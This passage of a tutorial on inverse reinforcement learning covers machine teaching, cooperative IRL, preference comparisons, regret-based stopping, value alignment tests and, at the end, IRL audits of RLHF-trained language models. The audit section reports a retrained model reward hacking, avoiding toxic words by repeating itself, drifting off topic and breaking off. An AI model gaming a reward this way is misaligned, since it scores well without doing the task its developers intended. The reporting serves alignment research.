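Counting rewards did badly because it stopped too early. SCOT made far fewer errors than random choice with about the same number of demonstrations, but the regret from random choice was already small. Most of the errors SCOT prevented must therefore have added little regret.

### A yardstick for requests

A learner can't run SCOT, because the first step requires the policy it is trying to learn. But its requests can be compared with SCOT's afterwards in a simulation where the true reward is available, as Brown and Niekum did on 100 random 10 by 10 grids. Requesting behaviour where the policy is most uncertain ended up no better than requesting it at random. ActiveVaR, which selects requests where the apprentice could do worst, came close to SCOT's sequence.

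Brown and Niekum call this sequence an approximate lower bound on the number of requests. The bound is approximate partly because SCOT is a greedy algorithm. SCOT is also designed to supply every inequality, including those that hardly affect the apprentice's return, so a learner that needs only low regret could in principle stop sooner.

The teacher also has to describe the task in terms the learner can represent. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that lacks some of the features the true reward depends on. For example, a learner that can only distinguish state 1 from the other states can't learn to prefer state 3 to state 2. Haug and colleagues define a "teaching risk" that measures how far a policy can fall short of the best achievable reward while looking optimal to such a learner, and propose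 that the teacher reduce it by giving the learner new features.

### When teaching means earning less

SCOT's teacher always shows optimal behaviour and chooses only where to start. A teacher can sometimes convey more by acting suboptimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach even if nobody sets teaching as a goal.

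In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more:

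| Human makes | Worth | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. Making one of each is the better choice when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. The robot wrongly concludes that θ is 0.5, but still makes the right decision. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most preferences are strong enough that the human's best action already leads the robot to the right choice.

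Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with several areas of high reward. A demonstrator that just maximised reward went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The teacher instead chose the trajectory τ that maximised

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward that the trajectory earns. The second penalises features that differ from those the robot would expect under the true reward, with weight η. This teacher visited more than one good area. Over 500 random rewards, with three features or ten, the robot had lower regret after teaching than after ordinary demonstrations.

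The robot learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of randomness in the human's behaviour. If it assumed the human was perfectly optimal, it expected the same trajectory under many different rewards, so the human couldn't signal which reward was true.

### How well people teach

These teachers were programs that could calculate what the learner would conclude. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that ordinary near-optimal demonstrations may be easier for people to give, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task.

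Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to teach a simulated robot to navigate a map. The participants chose only the starting square, and the program filled in the best route. Of the 40 who were told only to pick the most informative paths, five gave an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 also read a short explanation that advised them to start where the alternative routes were also good, and 17 of them taught optimally. The explanation reduced the average remaining uncertainty about the reward on all four tasks, but significantly on only one. Even with this help, most people's teaching was far from the best possible. Some assumed that the longest path was the most informative, and others started too close to the goal.

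People change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner watching them could find it. For two of the goals, one way of approaching made the destination clearer. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner chose it in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

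In the second experiment, the grid had tiles in three colours, each either safe or penalised. Participants who were showing visited a wider range of safe colours and revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those who were doing. This didn't reduce their scores, because safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching inferred the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing.

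### Mistaking teaching for doing, and doing for teaching

The standard algorithm in that experiment allowed for some randomness in people's behaviour, but a learner that uses exact inequalities can draw badly wrong conclusions from the same kind of teaching. Suppose the true rewards in the running example are (0, 0, 1), and a teacher pauses in state 2 for a step to show that the state is harmless. The learner infers that r₂ = r₃, as it did with the coin-tossing demonstrator, even though r₂ is 0 and r₃ is 1.

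A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary behaviour as teaching. Suppose the original demonstrator happens to start in state 3 and stays there. A learner that takes this for teaching can reason that someone with the policy (go, go, stay) would have started in state 1, where one demonstration shows the whole policy. So it rejects that policy, which is the true one and was also the most likely explanation (probability 3/5).

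Brown and Niekum built a learner, BIO-IRL, that applies this reasoning less strictly. It multiplies the usual probability of the demonstrations under each reward by exp(−λ × gap). The gap is the difference in informativeness between the actual demonstrations and the ones SCOT would have chosen for that reward, and λ is the learner's confidence that it is being taught. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, BIO-IRL learned faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right.

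If the learner doesn't know which kind of behaviour it is watching, it is safer to assume ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a literal reading is more robust to a wrong assumption in any game where the two players share the same payoff, and report experiments with human data that support this. We can see why by comparing three pairs:

- A literal learner watches someone who is just doing the task. This is the baseline.
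- A literal learner watches a teacher who adapts to it. The teacher could have just done the task, so it changes its behaviour only if the result is at least as good as the baseline.
- A learner that expects teaching watches someone who is just doing the task. The literal reading is the best response to such a person, so the result is at most as good as the baseline.

The second step relies on the teacher knowing how the learner will interpret its behaviour, and the person who paused in state 2 did not know this.

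Teaching can also help a learner cope with human error. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) simulated a human and a robot preparing one of four recipes, which only the human knew. The pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human chose actions somewhat randomly. When the human didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was rational and about 40% if the human chose somewhat randomly.

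A demonstrator may still be learning the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer which fruit they like from their choices. Someone who is still finding out will tend to repeat the button that gave them the fruit they like. But the algorithm inferring the preferences has to know which kind of person it is watching. In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, mistaking one for the other left the probability of the true reward barely above its starting value of 4%.

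### Comparisons, corrections and menus

Instead of asking for a demonstration, the learner can show the person two trajectories and ask which is better. The answer gives a single inequality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this to most other kinds of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. They translate every option into a trajectory, or a mixture of trajectories, and the constraint is that the chosen one earns at least as much as each of the others. For example, switching a robot off means the person would rather it stayed where it is than carried on.

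The table applies this to the running example, starting in state 1. Each row is a separate case, and the last column uses the normal prior.

| Form | Options | Choice | Constraint | Share of rewards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | stay in 1; stop in 2 | stop in 2 | r₂ ≥ r₁ | 1/2 |
| Off switch | switch the robot off in 2; let it circle forever | switch it off | 3r₂ ≥ r₁ + 2r₃ | 1/2 |
| Correction | hold the robot in 1; let it stop in 2; push it on to 3 | push it on | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ and r₃ ≥ r₂ | 1/4 |
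| Demonstration | every trajectory from 1 | go to 3 and stay | the same two | 1/4 |

Choosing from a menu of three trajectories would give the same two inequalities as the correction, and choosing from a menu of k gives k − 1, some of which may be redundant. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same approach for six forms of feedback, including ratings and descriptions.

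A comparison or a menu specifies the options exactly, but a learner interpreting a demonstration or a correction has to assume which options the person considered. If someone stops in state 2 because they don't know that a robot can reach state 3, a learner that assumes they did know will infer r₂ ≥ r₃, which may exclude the true reward. Jeon and colleagues describe wrong assumptions about the options as a major concern for reward learning in general.

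Comparisons can also reveal things that demonstrations in the same environment never will. Suppose the learner already knows the original demonstrator's full policy, so that x could still be anywhere from −1 to 1. It can ask whether the person would rather stay in state 2 forever, or go to state 3 for one step and then to state 1 for good. The occupancy frequencies are (0, 2, 0) and (1/2, 1, 1/2), so staying is better if

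2r₂ ≥ r₁/2 + r₂ + r₃/2, which is the same as x ≥ 1/2.

This demonstrator would never show either trajectory, because it doesn't stop in state 2 and never leaves state 3. Under the normal prior, the answer gives 0.92 bits of information, while another demonstration would give none. The learner can test other values of x by asking about other pairs of trajectories, so it can narrow the range further without building a new environment.

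The demonstration is the better first request because it yields 1.55 bits, while a comparison can yield at most 1. Jeon and colleagues also found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning, in simulations where the learner chose the form of each request by its information gain. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) likewise argues for collecting comparisons after the learner has taken the demonstrations into account.

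### Effort and wrong answers

The best form of request depends on how long it takes and how often people get it wrong, as well as how much information it yields. A comparison that yields 1 bit gives more information per minute than a demonstration that yields 1.55 bits if it takes less than about 65% as long. But if people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, an evenly balanced comparison yields only 0.53 bits. At 20% it yields 0.28, so it would take five or six comparisons to match one demonstration without errors.

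As with the gambles, people are most likely to err when the two options are close in value. With x = 0.3, the two trajectories in the example above are worth 0.6 and 0.8, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would pick the better one only 55% of the time.

The rule for choosing comparisons can make this worse. A popular one is volume removal, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* credits to Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes it as choosing the pair of trajectories for which even the less informative answer removes as much volume as possible from the distribution over rewards. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, an answer removes a fraction of each reward's volume equal to the probability that a person with that reward would have given the other answer. The volumes removed by the two answers add up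 to the whole, so the less informative answer can never remove more than half. A pair of identical trajectories reaches this maximum because everyone answers at random, but the learner finds out nothing. The jail state caused the same problem, and information gain solves it in both cases by subtracting the person's own randomness.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested volume removal and information gain with simulated users and real people, including on a physical robot arm. Volume removal produced several comparisons whose options people couldn't tell apart, while information gain avoided them. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially early on, and the learner needed less data. Letting the simulated users answer "about equal" helped volume removal a lot, but information gain still learned faster.

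*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) found that earlier methods of active learning from comparisons were not designed to handle false answers and so were highly vulnerable to them.

The learner can also get more from each comparison by asking a follow-up question. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added a question about the features of the trajectories, and in simulations the learner found the true reward much faster than with comparisons alone. The advantage was largest when people were fully aware of what they wanted. In the experiment reported in *Show or Tell?*, differences in how teacher and learner saw the situation harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

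If people can choose which form of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot heading for a goal near lava, where the person could either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, the person switched the robot off. A robot that also learned from the choice not to correct it became more confident that lava was bad, and had lower regret in new environments. The advantage was zero if the person chose between the two at random, and grew as the choice became more rational. With a real robot, the person might also press the switch because the arm is too heavy to push, and a robot that ignores this effort would draw the wrong conclusion about the lava.

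## Deciding when to stop and testing the inferred reward

Answers can only remove rewards from the feasible set, so a learner that keeps asking will end up with a small set even if it has removed the true reward. The size of the set is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. The easiest first check is whether any useful reward is left.

### When no useful reward fits

If rewards depend only on states, a reward that is the same in every state always fits, so the feasible set is never empty. If no other reward fits, that is a warning sign. Suppose the original demonstrator declines the gamble at p = 1/2 but accepts it at p = 1/4. The first choice requires x to be at least 1/2, and the second requires it to be at most 1/4, so only equal rewards explain both choices and the earlier behaviour. A learner that has fixed r₁ at 0 and r₃ at 1 has ruled out equal rewards, so it finds the set empty.

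*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a linear program that detects this. It is meant for a designer who wants a reward that makes certain policies optimal and all others worse, but a learner can use it on policies it has observed. The program looks for a reward that gives all the observed policies the same value, and gives every policy that differs from one of them in exactly one state a value lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is zero, no reward makes the observed policies optimal and all others worse. The program takes polynomial time because there are few single-state changes to check.

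In the running example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a start in state 1, the largest ε is 3/7 for the original demonstrator and zero for the one who circles forever. With a start in state 3, ε is also zero for the original demonstrator, but this is a false alarm. Changing its action in state 1 doesn't affect what it does from state 3, so no reward can make that change worse. The return form of the inequalities avoids this problem.

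A genuine zero has three possible causes. The easiest to check is a wrong model of the environment. For example, if the "go" button in state 3 is broken and leaves the agent where it is, a demonstrator who always presses "go" will walk to state 3 and stay there. Many rewards explain that behaviour. But a learner that has only the button presses, and whose model assumes the button works, will infer that the demonstrator is circling. Comparing the recorded next states with those the model predicts reveals the error.

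Another cause is a mistake by the demonstrator. If dropping one observation makes a wide set of rewards possible again, the learner can request a repeat of that demonstration and check whether the odd action recurs.

The last possibility is that the demonstrator acts sensibly but no reward on these states and actions expresses what it wants. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the task is to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. For instance, a person might alternate between two rooms whatever they do, and press a red or a blue button in each. They want one press of each colour and don't mind which goes where, so on some days they press red in the first room and blue in the second, and on other days the reverse. Any reward that makes both patterns optimal must make the two buttons equally good in each room, so pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, even though the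 person doesn't want that.

Slack doesn't help here. The return is a sum of one term per room, so the two mixed policies together earn as much as the two single-colour ones, and no reward can make both mixed policies better than both single-colour ones. But if the state also recorded the last button pressed, a reward for changing colour would express the preference.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments. In almost every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express, and they found more of them when the policies in a set differed more from each other. They also show that each of several environments can have a reward that explains the behaviour there, even though no single reward explains the behaviour in all of them, as with the two gambles. A learner with several environments should therefore run the program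 on all of them together.

Passing this check means less if rewards may depend on actions, because some reward of that kind then explains any single policy.

### How much the chosen policy could still lose

If useful rewards remain, the learner can calculate the worst regret of its chosen policy, meaning the largest regret the policy could have under any of those rewards. We used the worst regret earlier to choose a policy, and the learner can also use it to decide when to stop, by stopping once it falls below a tolerance. As before, its value depends on how we fix the scale of the rewards.

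The learner also has to specify where it will use the policy. In the original environment, copying the original demonstrator has a worst regret of zero once its whole policy is known. Suppose instead that the learner will later face one of the gambles but doesn't yet know which, and set r₁ = 0 and r₃ = 1. If p lies outside the remaining range of x, the right choice is clear. The worst p is in the middle of the range, where either choice could lose as much as the width of the range. The table extends the earlier halving search by one request and assumes x is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

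| Requests answered | Range of x | Worst regret | Regret exceeded with 5% probability | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1/4 to 5/16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, a learner that uses the average stops after three requests, and one that uses the worst case stops after five. The fourth column shows the value at risk that ActiveVaR used to choose requests, which also gives five here. Bajgar and colleagues give this kind of guarantee, with a tolerance for the regret and a probability of exceeding it.

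For large problems, the quantile is much easier to estimate than the worst case. Finding the worst regret takes one linear program for each alternative policy, and there may be too many policies to check. To estimate the quantile, the learner can draw rewards from its posterior and calculate the regret under each. If 59 independent draws all give a regret below the tolerance, the learner can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the posterior probability is on rewards that keep the regret below the tolerance, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

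These figures are reliable only if the learner hasn't already excluded the true reward. Suppose x is 0.3 but the demonstrator declines the gamble at p = 1/2 by accident. The range then shrinks to between 1/2 and 9/16 after five requests, and the calculated worst regret is 0.06, the same as without the mistake. If the learner then meets a gamble with p = 0.49, it will stay in state 2, which is worth 0.6, instead of taking the gamble, which is worth 0.98, so the true regret is 0.38.

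### Grading a reward instead of ruling it in or out

One mistake by the demonstrator can exclude the true reward, because the feasible set excludes a reward whether it fails an inequality narrowly or badly. *Reward Compatibility* instead proposes grading each reward by the best return under it minus the demonstrator's return under it, so zero means a perfect fit and larger numbers mean a worse one.

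For example, suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so both are outside the feasible set, but the first has a grade of 0.01 and the second has a grade of 1. In the running example from state 1, the rewards (2, 0, 3) have a grade of 0.5 and the rewards (3, 0, 2) have a grade of 2.

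This is the slack from the section on mistakes, used in reverse. We choose a reward and find how much slack it needs. If we know that the demonstrator falls short of the best return by between L and U, the grade becomes the distance from that slack to the interval.

Estimating a reward's grade takes far less data than learning the feasible set. For example, a one-step task might have 1,000 equally likely starting states and two actions, one that always earns an unknown reward θ between −1 and 1 and one that earns nothing. If the demonstrator picks the first action everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 fits, but if it picks the other action in a single state, only θ = 0 fits. To learn the feasible set, the learner must therefore check all 1,000 states. But that one deviation changes the grade of θ = 1 by only 0.001, which a learner can usually ignore.

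The method has two phases:

1. The learner explores the environment widely enough to estimate the best return for any reward someone might propose later.
2. Given a candidate reward, it averages what the recorded demonstrations earn under that reward, subtracts this from the estimated best return, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold.

If the estimated grades are off by at most ε, a learner that accepts rewards with estimated grades up to Δ + ε keeps every reward whose true grade is at most Δ and accepts none whose true grade is above Δ + 2ε. When known features describe the rewards and transitions, the amount of exploration this requires depends on the number of features and the length of the task, not on the number of states.

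A good grade can be uninformative, since the all-zero reward gets a perfect one. As with slack, grades are comparable only between rewards on the same scale. The grade also doesn't test a reward on choices the demonstrator never faced. For example, every value of x from −1 to 1 has a grade of zero in the original environment.

### Predicting behaviour that the learner hasn't seen

A common way to test a fitted model is to hold back some data and see whether the model predicts it. For an inferred reward, the usefulness of this test depends heavily on where the held-back data come from. Depending on its penalty, the margin rule returned (−1, −1, 1), where x = 0, or (−1, 0, 1), where x = 1/2. Both rewards perfectly predict every further recording in the original environment. Such recordings can show that the demonstrator makes mistakes or that the learner misjudged the discount factor, but they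 cannot distinguish rewards that agree on the best policy.

A recording from a new environment can distinguish the two rewards. At p = 1/4, the first reward predicts that the demonstrator will gamble, and the second predicts that it will stay. With a true x of 0.3, the demonstrator stays, so the first reward's prediction is wrong.

The second reward is also wrong, but only on gambles with p between 0.3 and 0.5. If the learner draws p at random between 0 and 1, each gamble has a one in five chance of exposing the error, so the learner needs 14 gambles for a 95% chance of finding it. It would need far fewer if it chose the gambles well.

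### A short test built from the same inequalities

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) works out how to choose such questions. A tester with known values wants to find out, with as few questions as possible, whether an agent shares them. The paper compares this to a driving test. The agent counts as ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy's return under the tester's reward is within ε of the best possible. The tester only needs to learn whether the agent's reward is acceptable, not what it is.

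The questions come from the tester's own Bellman inequalities. For every state, the tester writes down that each of its best actions must be better than each of the others, expresses this as an inequality in the rewards, and removes the inequalities that follow from the rest. With rewards (1, 2, 4) in the running example, two are left:

r₂ + r₃ > 2r₁ and r₃ > r₂.

These are the inequalities that the learner derived from the original demonstrator, but made strict, because an agent with a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the non-strict versions and might do anything. If the agent can state its reward, the tester only has to check it against the two inequalities. If the agent can only compare trajectories, the tester only has to ask whether it prefers walking to state 3 over staying in state 1, and whether it prefers walking to state 3 over stopping in state 2. If an agent passes, every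 policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the tester.

This guarantee assumes that the agent is rational, that its answers are true, and that its reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. Brown and colleagues also prove that if the tester can only sample actions, no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment. For example, an agent that presses buttons at random gets all three states of the running example right one time in eight.

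For this case they compare several rules for choosing states to ask about. Asking about states where the best action is far better than the average one produced many redundant questions. Turning SCOT's teaching demonstrations into questions caught nearly all of the misaligned agents. Asking only about the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities gave shorter tests but missed more misaligned agents.

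When the tester can't write down their values, a program can collect comparisons from them and use some of these as test questions. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, one test with six questions drawn from 100 comparisons was perfectly accurate. A pilot test using real people's comparisons reached 72% accuracy.

Passing a test in one environment guarantees nothing about others, so Brown and colleagues also designed a test that does provide such a guarantee, using two purpose-built environments. In every state of both, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the state the tester likes best or the one the tester likes least. The odds in the first environment are slightly too poor for the tester to accept, and those in the second are slightly better than the tester requires. To pass, the agent must stay in every state of the first and gamble in every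 state of the second.

A tester with x = 0.3 could use gambles at p = 0.29 and p = 0.31. An agent that passes has an x within 0.01 of the tester's. With a discount factor of 1/2, it loses at most 0.04 in any environment with these three states. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can lose up to 2, because the same error can recur on many more steps. Learning x to this precision took seven gambles, and greater precision takes more, but the test always needs two environments.

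We can test an inferred reward with the same pair of environments by swapping the roles, so that the learner builds the gambles from its estimate and the demonstrator answers. If the estimate is x = 1/2 and the true value is 0.3, the demonstrator accepts the gamble at p = 0.49, so the estimate fails the test.

But a precise test requires a very reliable demonstrator. At p = 0.31 the two options are worth 0.6 and 0.62, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better one only 50.5% of the time. An indifferent agent would also get both answers right by chance one time in four. For tests that use comparisons, Brown and colleagues suggest leaving out questions where the estimated difference in value is below ε, so that an agent doesn't fail because of a near tie.

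### Auditing language models

Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models to find out what objectives they learned in training. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the outputs and training raises the scores. The auditor tries to recover the reward model from the outputs.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that was linear in the model's internal representation of a text and scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the untrained model's toxic outputs by a margin. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for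 the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

They also used the inferred rewards to train the models again. The table shows how often the models then produced toxic text.

| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward inferred after the original RLHF had gone badly | 16.5% | 23.6% |

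The match for the smaller model is good evidence that the inferred reward works as a substitute for the original reward. The result for the larger model is weaker evidence, because even the original reward barely changed that model.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, so they are weaker evidence than they look that the original reward was recovered. The inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the original did, so they can't be the same reward, since an exact reconstruction would have reproduced the original's errors. Eight of the rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues obtained at different points in the fitting also performed about equally well but assigned very different scores. They regard this ambiguity as a strength because a practitioner can choose among the rewards, but an auditor wants to know which one the model was trained on.

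Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, respond by inferring a distribution over rewards. They treat each prompt as a state and each complete output as an action, so every task lasts one step. For each prompt, they assume the trained model's output is probably better than the untrained model's, and they update the distribution in five rounds. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on toxicity. On helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly.

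The distribution narrowed with every round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. That holds within their model, but a distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer if the assumptions are wrong. Retraining is a more demanding check. Retraining with the average reward after the first round led to reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task. It avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier had.

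They also found that the uncertainty about an output's reward rose almost exactly with the output's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is largely because, for a linear reward, the variance they calculate is a weighted sum of squared features. They had centred those features on the training average, so the variance must grow with distance from that average. The uncertainty can still flag unfamiliar outputs, but it doesn't show that the inferred reward is right about familiar ones.

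Both audits pass the first check, since they found rewards that clearly separate the trained model's outputs from the untrained model's. Neither calculated how much a policy could lose under the rewards that still fit. Both predicted held-out text of the same kind. Bou and colleagues also found that uncertainty rose when they added irrelevant keywords to prompts, but this tested whether uncertainty works as a warning, not whether the reward predicts what the model does in a new situation. The retraining results come closest to measuring regret, but they cover only one reward at a time, on the task for which the researchers had inferred it.

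Comparing a trained model with its untrained version is also inherently limited, because anything that training changed can look like something that training rewarded. If the less toxic outputs happen to be shorter, the learner may infer a reward for brevity.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward from expert demonstrations to train a model with it. If the reward improves the model's responses, it is good enough for that purpose, even if the experts cared about something else. An auditor needs the actual objective, and outside an experiment has no original classifier to compare the inferred reward with. The auditor can still look for prompts where the remaining rewards give different outputs the highest score, and see what the model writes.
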